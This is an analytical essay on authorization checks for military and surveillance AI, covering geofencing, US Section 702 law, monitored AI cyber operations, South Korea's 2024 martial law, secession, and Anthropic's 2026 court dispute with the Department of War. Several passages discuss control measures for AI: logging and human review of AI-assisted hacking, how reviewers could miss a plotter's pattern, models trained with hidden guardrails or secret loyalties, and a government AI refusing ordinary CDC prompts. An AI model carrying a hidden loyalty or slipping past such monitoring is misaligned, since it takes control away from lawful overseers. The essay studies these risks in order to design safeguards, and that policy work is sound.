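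To apply the rule, an AI has to determine where a target is and who it is. Location is usually easier. Forethought's ideas for legislation include *geofencing*, which means programming a weapon not to work inside a marked area. An enemy could fake satellite navigation signals so that drones over the sea register as being over the capital and don't fire. A plotter could make drones over the capital register as being over the sea, so the drones should also compare the ground below them with a stored map. Nationality is much harder to determine because it isn't visible on camera.

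### Testing the rule

Forethought words the rule in two ways that sound alike but give different answers.

| Target | "Never fire on citizens" | "Operate only abroad, or at home against invaders and AI systems" |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier in an occupied port | Allowed | Allowed |
| Citizen planting a bomb for the enemy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Foreign student at a protest at home | Allowed | Forbidden |
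| Citizen serving in the enemy's army abroad | Forbidden | Allowed |

Inside the country, a rule limiting where weapons may operate is safer than a ban on firing alone, which would let a plotter surround parliament with drones as long as they didn't shoot.

Suppose the enemy lands 2,000 soldiers, who occupy a port and sleep in buildings full of citizens. The drones are allowed to attack the soldiers, but a rule against any shot that might kill a citizen would protect them whenever they stayed indoors. It makes more sense to forbid only aiming at citizens and let the law of war govern harm to bystanders. Even then, an invader who takes off his uniform looks much like a resident who has picked up a rifle to resist him. If a tenth of the invaders fight in civilian clothes, human troops have to find 200 of them, house by house. That share would grow once the enemy learned that the drones wouldn't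 shoot at people who might be citizens.

Citizens who commit sabotage for the enemy are a smaller problem, because there are usually few of them and police can arrest someone planting a bomb under a railway bridge. A citizen who parks a truck near an air base and releases fifty attack drones is more dangerous. The rule lets the base's automated defences shoot the drones down if AI flies them, but it doesn't clearly cover drones that the citizen steers by radio. It should let the defences fire at any unmanned aircraft that attacks.

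The rule would weaken a country most in an armed uprising that a rival supports. Suppose 5,000 citizens, armed by the rival and joined by 200 of its officers, seize a border province on the day the rival's fleet sails. The drones might be allowed to fire at the officers, but not at the citizens around them, so the army has to do the fighting. A government with 20,000 soldiers could send 15,000 of them and leave the fleet to the drones. If it had cut its army to 5,000 because drones were cheaper, it would have only one soldier for each rebel and no reserves.

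Human troops can therefore fill the gap only if the government has kept paying for them. If each soldier costs $100,000 a year, an invented figure, the 15,000 extra soldiers cost $1.5 billion a year, which could have bought drones to use against the fleet. The formula for a check's cost omits this expense because it counts losses order by order, and the government pays soldiers whether or not it gives any orders. The government could save some of the money by letting unarmed drones watch roads and carry supplies during an uprising.

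The gap also helps people plotting a conventional coup. If drones can't fire on citizens, they can't stop a battalion from storming the president's office, because its soldiers are citizens. A small army also gives plotters fewer soldiers to win over. If a tenth of the army is enough, they need 2,000 soldiers out of 20,000 but only 500 out of 5,000.

A citizen who joins the enemy's army abroad should get no special protection in battle. Drones that had to rule out citizens before each shot could hardly fire, and the enemy could shield every unit by putting one such volunteer in it. But a rule that protected citizens only inside the country would also let a president send a drone after an exiled opponent. Planners usually have days to prepare an attack on a named person, so the government could require a nationality check and a court's consent for those attacks without slowing a battle.

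It also matters who decides that there are invaders. If the president can decide alone, he can call protesters foreign commandos and use drones against them. The drones could instead be locked against use inside the country until two of three approvers and a legislative leader sign a declaration that names an area and a number of days. A landing at night leaves little time for signatures, so the government might approve drone use on the beaches in advance and keep the lock in place for cities.

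### How surveillance law sorts people

Intelligence agencies have had to separate foreigners from citizens for decades, though with far more time than a drone has. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they collect calls, emails and other messages from American communications companies without a court order for each target. Instead, a special court approves their general procedures once a year. Each target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the office that oversees US intelligence, says that officials must give a written, factual explanation for each phone number or email address they select. There were about 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies also have rules about what to presume when they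 don't know whether a term used to search the collected messages belongs to an American.

Such presumptions would matter for AI as well. If an AI presumed that people of unknown citizenship were foreign, it would spy on some citizens. If it presumed that they were citizens, a foreign agent could hide by revealing little about himself.

The programme collects citizens' messages because foreigners write to them. If a foreign arms dealer emails a shipping clerk in Ohio, the agency gets the clerk's replies too. A fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) says information on an American enters the system only when a foreign target is talking to or about that person. But officials can search the stored messages for the clerk's name without a warrant. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, says officials have made baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress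 and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Lawyers disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they don't, because the government may read information it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI may look at a suspect's tax returns. The special court has agreed four times. In February 2025 a district court became the first to require a warrant, in *Hasbajrami*, and the case was on appeal in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

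Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but orders already in force continue until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Collection can therefore go on until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In late November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

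If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such orders covered only 606 targets in 2025, so the government would have to get several hundred times as many or give up most of its targets. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence, including an executive order if necessary.

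The repeal also removed two sections that required a court order before the government targeted an American abroad. An AI trained on the law as it stood in 2025 would look for an order under sections that no longer exist. A government that wants its AI to follow surveillance law will have to keep updating the AI, and somebody will have to check the updates.

Agencies can also buy data on citizens from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, including records that the government might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The lapse of Section 702 doesn't affect these purchases. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says the government wants to use AI on information about potentially millions of Americans from brokers and from Section 702. Because an AI could read all of this, which no person could, Forethought wants surveillance rules adjusted and suggests closing the loophole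 that lets agencies buy such records without a warrant.

### Would a ban on mass surveillance protect foreign agents?

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to accept a ban on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance. How much such a ban would hinder the search for foreign agents depends on how investigators find them. Suppose a country with 250 million adults contains 500 agents. An AI reads everyone's messages and purchase records, and flags 90 percent of the agents and 0.1 percent of everyone else. That is 450 agents and about 250,000 innocent people. Now suppose the AI looks only at the 20,000 people who have been in touch with known foreign spies, including half the agents. It flags 225 agents and about 20 innocent people.

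Human investigators could follow up the 245 names from the narrower search but not the 250,000 from the broader one, so the ban does little harm to security when humans do the investigating. It would do more harm if AI could investigate 250,000 people cheaply, because without the ban the country might catch another 225 agents. But the government would also have investigated about 250,000 innocent citizens, and a president looking for compromising material on his opponents would find plenty of it in the files.

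The American figures suggest that a government can find at least some foreign agents with targeted methods. Of the 606 people or groups that officials targeted with individual court orders in 2025, 49 were "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and some companies. A ban on mass surveillance would still allow those orders, but it might prevent the government from noticing such people in the first place if the first clue came from purchased data.

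The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that the FBI cut its searches for Americans in Section 702 data from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. It also calls the programme indispensable and credits it with 77 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on Russia and on Iran, and 53 percent on China. Together, the figures suggest that many of the earlier searches added little, though the FBI might not know about agents it had missed. The percentages also cover everything the programme collects, and a warrant rule for searches about Americans would not affect most of that. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers show.

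An AI under such a ban would have to decide what "mass domestic surveillance" covers. If the term covers only collecting messages inside the country, the AI could still search foreign collections for any citizen's name and analyse any data the government bought. If every search about an American needed a court order, the FBI would have needed about 20 orders a day in 2025. Some of those searches look for victims of foreign hackers. A court could hardly find probable cause that a hacked hospital is a foreign agent, so a warrant rule would need an exception for searches about victims, perhaps with their consent.

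The government could also check who is searching and why, without changing which searches are permitted. Lawyers at the National Security Agency must already approve each search term that identifies an American before analysts use it to search the contents of messages, and the Justice Department reviews all the approvals afterwards. This form of co-approval does little to slow searches in wartime as long as the lawyers are available at night. It protects citizens less if the president appoints all the lawyers.

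### Cyber tools work on both sides of the border

Foreign and domestic targets are hardest to separate in cyber operations. A flaw that an AI finds in a common type of router could expose both the enemy's defence ministry and the opposition party's offices. Forethought points out that defenders have to find flaws in order to fix them, so it may be hard to train an AI to help with defence but not attack. A government faces much the same difficulty if it wants to attack foreign adversaries without making it easier to attack allies or targets at home.

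Enemy hackers may attack a country through computers they have taken over inside it. Defenders might then have to disable a citizen's router to stop an attack on the power grid, and an AI that refused every domestic target could not help them. The government could let the AI act with the owner's consent or under a court order, but the court would have to work quickly.

Forethought would forbid hacks that could help a coup, including hacks against the government, AI developers and the bodies that oversee them. It accepts that developers may not always be able to build this rule into the AI, so it proposes that the government extensively monitor and log the AI's help with attacks and early defensive work, and have several people review that help with AI assistance. Defensive work needs monitoring because someone could pretend to look for flaws to fix and then keep them for his own use. There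 should also be strong arguments that nobody can break into the monitoring system, even with new hacking methods that the AI discovers.

Monitoring need not delay most operations. An AI can spend weeks studying the fleet's navigation software while reviewers read its logs, and only the final attack has to wait for their approval. That is also the best point to require approval, because reviewers can then check the list of targets, whereas the same software flaw could exist in any country's systems. An attack in progress has to be countered within seconds, so reviewers would need to approve the defensive methods in advance and read the logs later.

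The logs list the flaws that the country plans to exploit, so an enemy who stole them could fix every one before the war. If each reviewer has a 1 percent chance of leaking the logs in a year, the total risk is about 2 percent with two reviewers and nearly 10 percent with ten. The loss from a leak belongs in X, the formula's term for enemy exploitation of the check. The government could reduce this risk by showing each reviewer only some of the operations, but a plotter might then be able to hide a pattern because no reviewer would see all of it.

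### Martial law in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, invoked a foreign enemy against his own parliament when he declared martial law on television at 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. He cited "North Korean communist forces" and "antistate forces", according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* (2024). The military decree, as translated in The Standard's *Full text of South Korea's martial law decree* (2024), referred to anti-state forces "active within the Republic of Korea" and banned all political activities, including those of the National Assembly. The army chief, General Park An-su, took charge of martial law, helicopters landed on the Assembly's roof and troops briefly entered the building, Fortune (2024) reported.

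Despite the troops, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously against martial law, according to a second report from Fortune (2024). The constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly demands it, and Yoon did so at 4:30 a.m. Several commanders also refused orders during the crisis.

Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and found that the decree lacked legal grounds and had not followed the required procedures. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly because he had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate. At the time, he was also appealing a life sentence for rebellion.

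A fully obedient drone force would probably have sealed the Assembly, which the soldiers failed to do. Drones could have done it within minutes of the order, and no commander could have refused to send them. If the lawmakers had been unable to meet and vote, Yoon would not have been obliged to end martial law that night.

A force with authorization checks would have done better, but how much better depends on the check. A check on the president's identity and office would have let the order through, because it really did come from him. A procedural check might have included whether the cabinet had deliberated. Yoon had called in 11 members, but several testified that he only informed them of his decision. The courts found that he also falsified the official proclamation to cover up the lapse, so an AI that relied on the president's paperwork might have been deceived. Requiring each minister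 to sign with a separate key would have been safer.

A simpler rule, never to keep lawmakers out of the Assembly, would have worked without any judgment about the cabinet or North Korea. The Assembly can end martial law, so an order that stops it from meeting disables the main check on the president. The rule would not have weakened South Korea's defenses at the border. It would have caused trouble only if enemy commandos had really been in the building, and human soldiers could have dealt with them.

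An AI could easily have verified the vote from the lawmakers' signatures. But a model that read the constitution literally might have kept the building sealed until the president lifted martial law himself, as the text requires him to do. The designers would have to state in advance whether the drones should withdraw after the vote or wait for the president.

Forethought's rule would have kept armed autonomous drones away from the Assembly, so the order would have gone to soldiers, who could refuse it. But Yoon's speech also shows how a president might try to use the rule's exception for invasions. He blamed North Korean forces, and if his word had been enough to prove an invasion, the rule would have permitted the drones.

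The episode probably made South Korea's defence harder for a night, if only because the troops and helicopters at the Assembly were not available elsewhere and the army chief was busy enforcing a ban on politics. Kim writes that the crisis paralysed politics and high-level diplomacy and rattled financial markets. None of this directly measures readiness against North Korea. Martial law lasted only six hours, but a standoff of several weeks would have given the North a much better opportunity. Drones that refused to leave the border for the Assembly would have reduced that danger, and this benefit would count towards B because the check would have kept forces facing a foreign enemy. The danger would have grown if the drones had instead stopped obeying everyone as soon as they detected a constitutional crisis, so they should refuse only the order about the Assembly and still obey orders about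 the border.

### Secession and rival governments

The courts eventually settled who was right in Seoul, but when part of a country tries to leave, the two sides may not accept the same courts. Filan raised secession with Davidson on AXRP because he worried that AI that always follows the law could make countries too stable. He said the United States exists because part of the United Kingdom broke away illegally, and it is probably good that this can sometimes happen. Davidson had thought that a sensible, nuanced version of the law would leave enough room for change, but he conceded that in practice it might still lock in too much.

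Davidson imagined California illegally declaring independence, with the support of its own AI systems and most of the rest of the country. An automated military would have to either help suppress the secession or decline to. Its designers would have made that choice years earlier, perhaps without noticing. Davidson saw "no way to not give an answer", since California would leave if the drones did nothing.

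He offered two ways to choose. The AI could be told to act wisely in a constitutional crisis and weigh what is best for the broad future, or it could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. The second method would stop judges who wanted a coup from ordering one. Forethought also considers a good-faith version more promising than plain deference to a committee, though less well defined. The two methods could give opposite answers in Davidson's example. The secession is assumed to be illegal, so good-faith judges would presumably rule against it, while an AI told to be wise might side with California because most Americans do.

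Predicting how good-faith judges would rule seems better for a force that also has to fight foreign enemies. Commanders could study past rulings and have some idea what the drones would do. An AI told to be wise would have far more discretion, and might use it in a lawful war that it considered unwise. But Filan's worry remains, especially in authoritarian countries, where the law may offer no legitimate way to leave. He suggested that AI could favour pluralism over the letter of the law, but said he hadn't spent even ten minutes thinking about how that could go wrong.

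If California tried to secede, Forethought's rule about citizens would bar the national government from using autonomous weapons against Californians as long as it insisted they were still Americans. To use the weapons, the government would have to call California a foreign country, which is what the secessionists want. The rule would therefore leave the fighting to human soldiers, who might refuse. People who think some secessions should succeed may welcome this, but a foreign rival could exploit it by sponsoring a breakaway province next to its own border.

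A rival could sponsor a claimant to the national government too. Suppose enemy troops enter the capital and install a new president, who orders every drone to land. If the register of officeholders is in the capital, the enemy can edit it, and a system that obeys whoever the register names will land the drones. The government could keep copies in several cities and require officials in most of them to approve any change of president. It could also have the drones ignore changes made in occupied territory. But an elected president who had fled abroad might then keep control of the drones long after losing the next election.

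Two domestic claimants may disagree about who governs but agree about the foreign enemy. Besides finishing missions already approved, the drones could accept any new order that both claimants sign, and refuse orders from either to act against the other. This would not help if the claimants disagreed about whether to fight the foreign enemy, as the vice-president and the speaker did about the fleet.

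## When the company that makes the AI holds the check

A private company can also limit what a state's AI does. Anthropic's terms for the US Department of War included two such limits, and the two sides went to court in 2026 after the department tried to remove them. Officials had to explain to judges how the limits, or the company's power to set them, endangered military operations. The court record is some of the only public evidence on what harm a limit on military AI has done.

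### From contract terms to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the department's use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

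On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

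The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which labeled the company a security risk. The attack on Iran began a day later. Trump gave the department six months to phase out Claude, so it still had the model when it entered the war.

The formal designation relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it under each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute on September 25 by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels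 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the two exceptions restrict

The surveillance exception protects people inside the country. Amodei supports using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so the department could still use it to spy on foreign governments and look for their agents, though not by sifting through everyone's records. The weapons exception limits how the department can fight a foreign enemy. Both are conduct limits that apply no matter who gives the order, so they bind the president as much as a rogue colonel. A colonel could ask Claude to help human soldiers seize the legislature without breaking either one, although Claude's training might lead it to refuse.

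Amodei's reasons for the two exceptions also differ. He thinks mass surveillance of citizens is wrong even where it is legal, because the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons is that today's models aren't reliable enough to control them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the department make the models more reliable. If he is right about today's models, the weapons exception weakens the country little for now, because the country gives up only weapons that would often fail or kill the wrong people. The exception would weaken the country more as models improved, unless Anthropic dropped it.

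The exceptions were weak protection against a coup. Lin found that Anthropic had no technological way to enforce them and could not see how the department used Claude. The version for national security users has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. The exceptions therefore worked only if the department kept its word. An authorization check is supposed to stop a usurper and leave a lawful government free to fight, but these exceptions would hold back a lawful government that honours its contracts in a war and give a usurper no reason to comply.

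### Did the limits cost the military anything?

Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the exceptions had not been a barrier to the armed forces adopting Claude. The department's conduct supports him. While both exceptions were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

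But a company that can't see its customer's requests can't easily know which requests the customer chose not to make. Planners who knew about the weapons exception may have left Claude out of some projects from the start, which would leave no record of a refusal. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in calling its limits harmless.

The case against Anthropic comes mostly from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In a memo dated March 2, he warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

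The last complaint concerns a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an executive's question to a contractor had "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

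The Northern District of California found little evidence for the complaint. The record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it. Anthropic also could not have altered Claude or shut it down once the department had deployed it. The executive's question may have damaged the department's trust in its supplier, but there is no evidence that it delayed the operation.

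The "approval role" seems to have started as a concession, since it would allow some uses that the contract otherwise ruled out. Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. But this looser limit can be harder to fight with than a flat ban, because a planner who faces a ban knows in advance that she needs another tool. If she has to call for an exception, her attack depends on whether someone at the company answers, and the call adds delay and the risk that the link fails.

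Lin's account of the facts includes no military mission that Anthropic refused or delayed, but it does include refusals of civilian work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and its contractors to fix the problem. Neither exception caused those refusals, which resemble the ones military veterans got when they asked public models realistic questions. A government would face that problem even with a supplier that had no red lines.

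Amodei and Michael could both be right, because Amodei was describing the past and Michael was worried about the future. A supplier that can add limits later is riskier than one whose limits are fixed. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

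Some invented numbers show how much this might matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a supplier adds a limit which makes operations 30 percent less effective until the government replaces its model. If replacement takes six months, the average loss is

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percent a year. If a second supplier's model is already installed and the switch takes two weeks, the loss falls to about 0.1 percent. Both figures are probably too high, since a limit trained into the next model would not affect the copies that the military already has. A government worried about new red lines can thus protect itself fairly well by keeping a second supplier ready, without making the first one give up its limits.

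### How the judges read the dispute

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The law's definition of a supply chain risk covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority gave both words broad dictionary meanings. To manipulate is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to deny is to decline to allow it. On those meanings, Anthropic fits the definition because it controls how Claude behaves by training it and declines to allow certain uses. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

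Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes it, and that Anthropic shapes every new version. This describes the dependence fairly, because a supplier that can't interfere with a drone in flight still has a large say in what next year's drone will refuse to do.

The department tests each new version before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. Lin noted that the government had not explained why testing would miss a hidden bias. A hidden guardrail might be as hard to find by questioning a model as a narrow secret loyalty, and Lawfare reports that the government said it feared undisclosed guardrails. But that fear applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust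 of the company as its only argument specific to Anthropic.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean a deliberately subversive and deceptive act, because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had written its restrictions openly into a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority's use of a dictionary and argues that Congress had other threats in mind.

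The two courts disagreed less about the statutes than the results suggest. Lin's case involved an older law that covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition. They did disagree about the government's motives. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. She thought both were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit found instead that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

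Neither court measured how much the exceptions had weakened the military. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred to the department's judgment of the risk. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials have since urged the full court to rehear the case. They argue that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

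The majority's reading could also affect authorization checks. A company that trained drones to refuse a coup plotter's orders would be shaping a product to decline certain tasks. A secretary who disliked the check might call it a denial of function, and the company's good motives would be no defence. The company could reply that its drones refused only unlawful orders, so they denied the department nothing it was entitled to. Still, companies may leave such checks out rather than test that argument. Anthropic claims in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

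### Objecting to a limit, or to who holds it

When Hegseth announced the designation, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. A person can make that complaint and still think the limit is sensible. At the February meeting, Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Thayer (2026), who supported the government in court, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Amodei also wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

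Taken literally, the department's demand for any lawful use would still leave it bound by any limits Congress set, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The demand is also compatible with an authorization check, because a model could refuse a usurper's unlawful orders and still allow every lawful use. The department could accept such a check without giving up anything it asked Anthropic for, as long as the check seldom refused legitimate orders. It would be harder to agree on who decides what is lawful, since a check that accepted the secretary's own opinion would not restrain the secretary.

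Some of the department's complaints were about the limits themselves. Hegseth's January memorandum introduced the new contract language under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", and Michael objected that Anthropic's terms constrained the department "beyond what is in the law". One could separate objections to the limits from objections to a company's veto by asking whether an official would support the same limit in a statute, since an official who objects only to the veto should be willing to.

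OpenAI announced its agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. The agreement leaves operational decisions to the government. Techdirt quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling employees that they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so the agreement presumably permits any lawful use.

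The agreement also reportedly includes a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. In *A statement from Dario Amodei*, he apologized for the message's tone and described the message as an out-of-date assessment. How much such a layer limits the department depends on who controls it. If OpenAI ran it and could block requests as they arrived, OpenAI would have a more immediate veto than Anthropic ever had. If the department controlled the settings, the layer might stop a junior officer but not the secretary.

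### Supplier, court, legislature or commander

A government that wants a check has several possible holders to choose from, and the dispute gives some idea of how they would perform.

| Holder | How fast it can act | To whom it answers | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Before delivery, rarely during a battle | Its owners and customers | The next model, but not copies already delivered |
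| Court | Weeks for a temporary order, months for a ruling | Higher courts | Legal permission |
| Legislature | Often months or years | Voters | Legal permission and money |
| Chain of command | Seconds to hours | The head of government | A subordinate's order, but not the leader's |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Lin issued a temporary order 17 days later, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, even though it had agreed to hurry. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, partly because it was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court that defers to the military in wartime will seldom obstruct a military campaign, but it may also defer to a president who invents a foreign threat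 to justify using drones at home.

A supplier can refuse the government without risking a military career, but voters can't remove its chief executive. Competition also weakens its power to refuse. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If three companies supply models and only one insists on a limit, a plotter can use the other two. The limit would still delay him if the military's systems relied on that one company's model and took months to switch. The delay might defeat a hastily planned plot, but an official who had been preparing for a year would have time to switch first.

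A legislature can bind every supplier at once, so no company loses business by accepting the limit. It can also settle the rule long before a battle, so that orders aren't delayed. But a president may veto the bill or claim that it doesn't apply, as the fight over the war with Iran showed. Commanders can apply a rule far faster than any of the others, and they know most about the operation. They can stop a rogue colonel, but a president can replace a commander who refuses an order.

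A government might still want someone outside the chain of command to approve its largest operations. It would then lose less by giving the outsider a vote than a veto. In the earlier example, each approver was reachable with probability 0.9 and corruptible with probability 0.1. Suppose an outsider with the same probabilities joins three officers. If she has a veto, an order needs her approval and that of any two officers, whereas if she has a vote, it needs approval from any three of the four.

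| Rule | Chance that enough approvers are reachable | Chance that enough are corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three officers | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Two of three officers, and the outsider | 87.5% | 0.28% |
| Any three of the four | 94.8% | 0.37% |

If the outsider has a vote instead of a veto, she blocks fewer than half as many lawful orders and protects almost as well against a plotter. The protection would be weaker if the officers were likely to be corrupt together, because all three could then act without her. A legislator or a judge on call would suit the role better than a company executive, who has a duty to shareholders and may want the department's next contract.

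### Should the government build its own models?

A government with its own models would have no supplier to set red lines or withhold the next version. It would control the training data as well as the weights, so it could investigate a suspected secret loyalty without asking a company for access. Its engineers could also train the model on classified orders and the country's actual line of succession, which might reduce wrongful refusals. The D.C. Circuit's concern about a contractor shaping each new version would largely no longer apply.

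This independence might leave the military with worse AI. The department wanted Claude because it was good, and a state project would have to compete with private companies for researchers and computing power. If the government's model made operations 5 percent less effective, the loss would be more than three times the 1.5 percent a year lost in the example where a supplier adds new red lines. A project that started during a war would probably finish too late to help.

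The greater danger is at home. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms, explain why in public and sue, and a court could protect it from retaliation. Engineers on a secret government project would work for the official they might need to resist, and he could classify the dispute. Forethought describes a scenario in which a project head makes every new military system secretly loyal to himself. This is easier to imagine when nobody outside the project can inspect the work.

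This objection assumes that companies will act as an outside check, and many won't. Altman has disclaimed any say over operations, and a company's chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in its AI just as a government official could. Anthropic's exceptions also depended on a few people the public had not chosen. Private ownership makes it possible for a company to resist, but a country would be unwise to rely on that resistance.

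A government could instead buy models from several companies and own the separate software that decides whether an order may go ahead, much as Wei and Shu propose. A company could then refuse to sell its next model, but it could not control individual orders. The software could accept changes only after outside auditors had examined them and both the department and a legislative committee had signed them, so that the department could not weaken the check on its own. Almost all of this work would happen before a battle. The committee would still need a way to approve urgent repairs in wartime, because an enemy who found a flaw in the software could exploit it before the committee next met.
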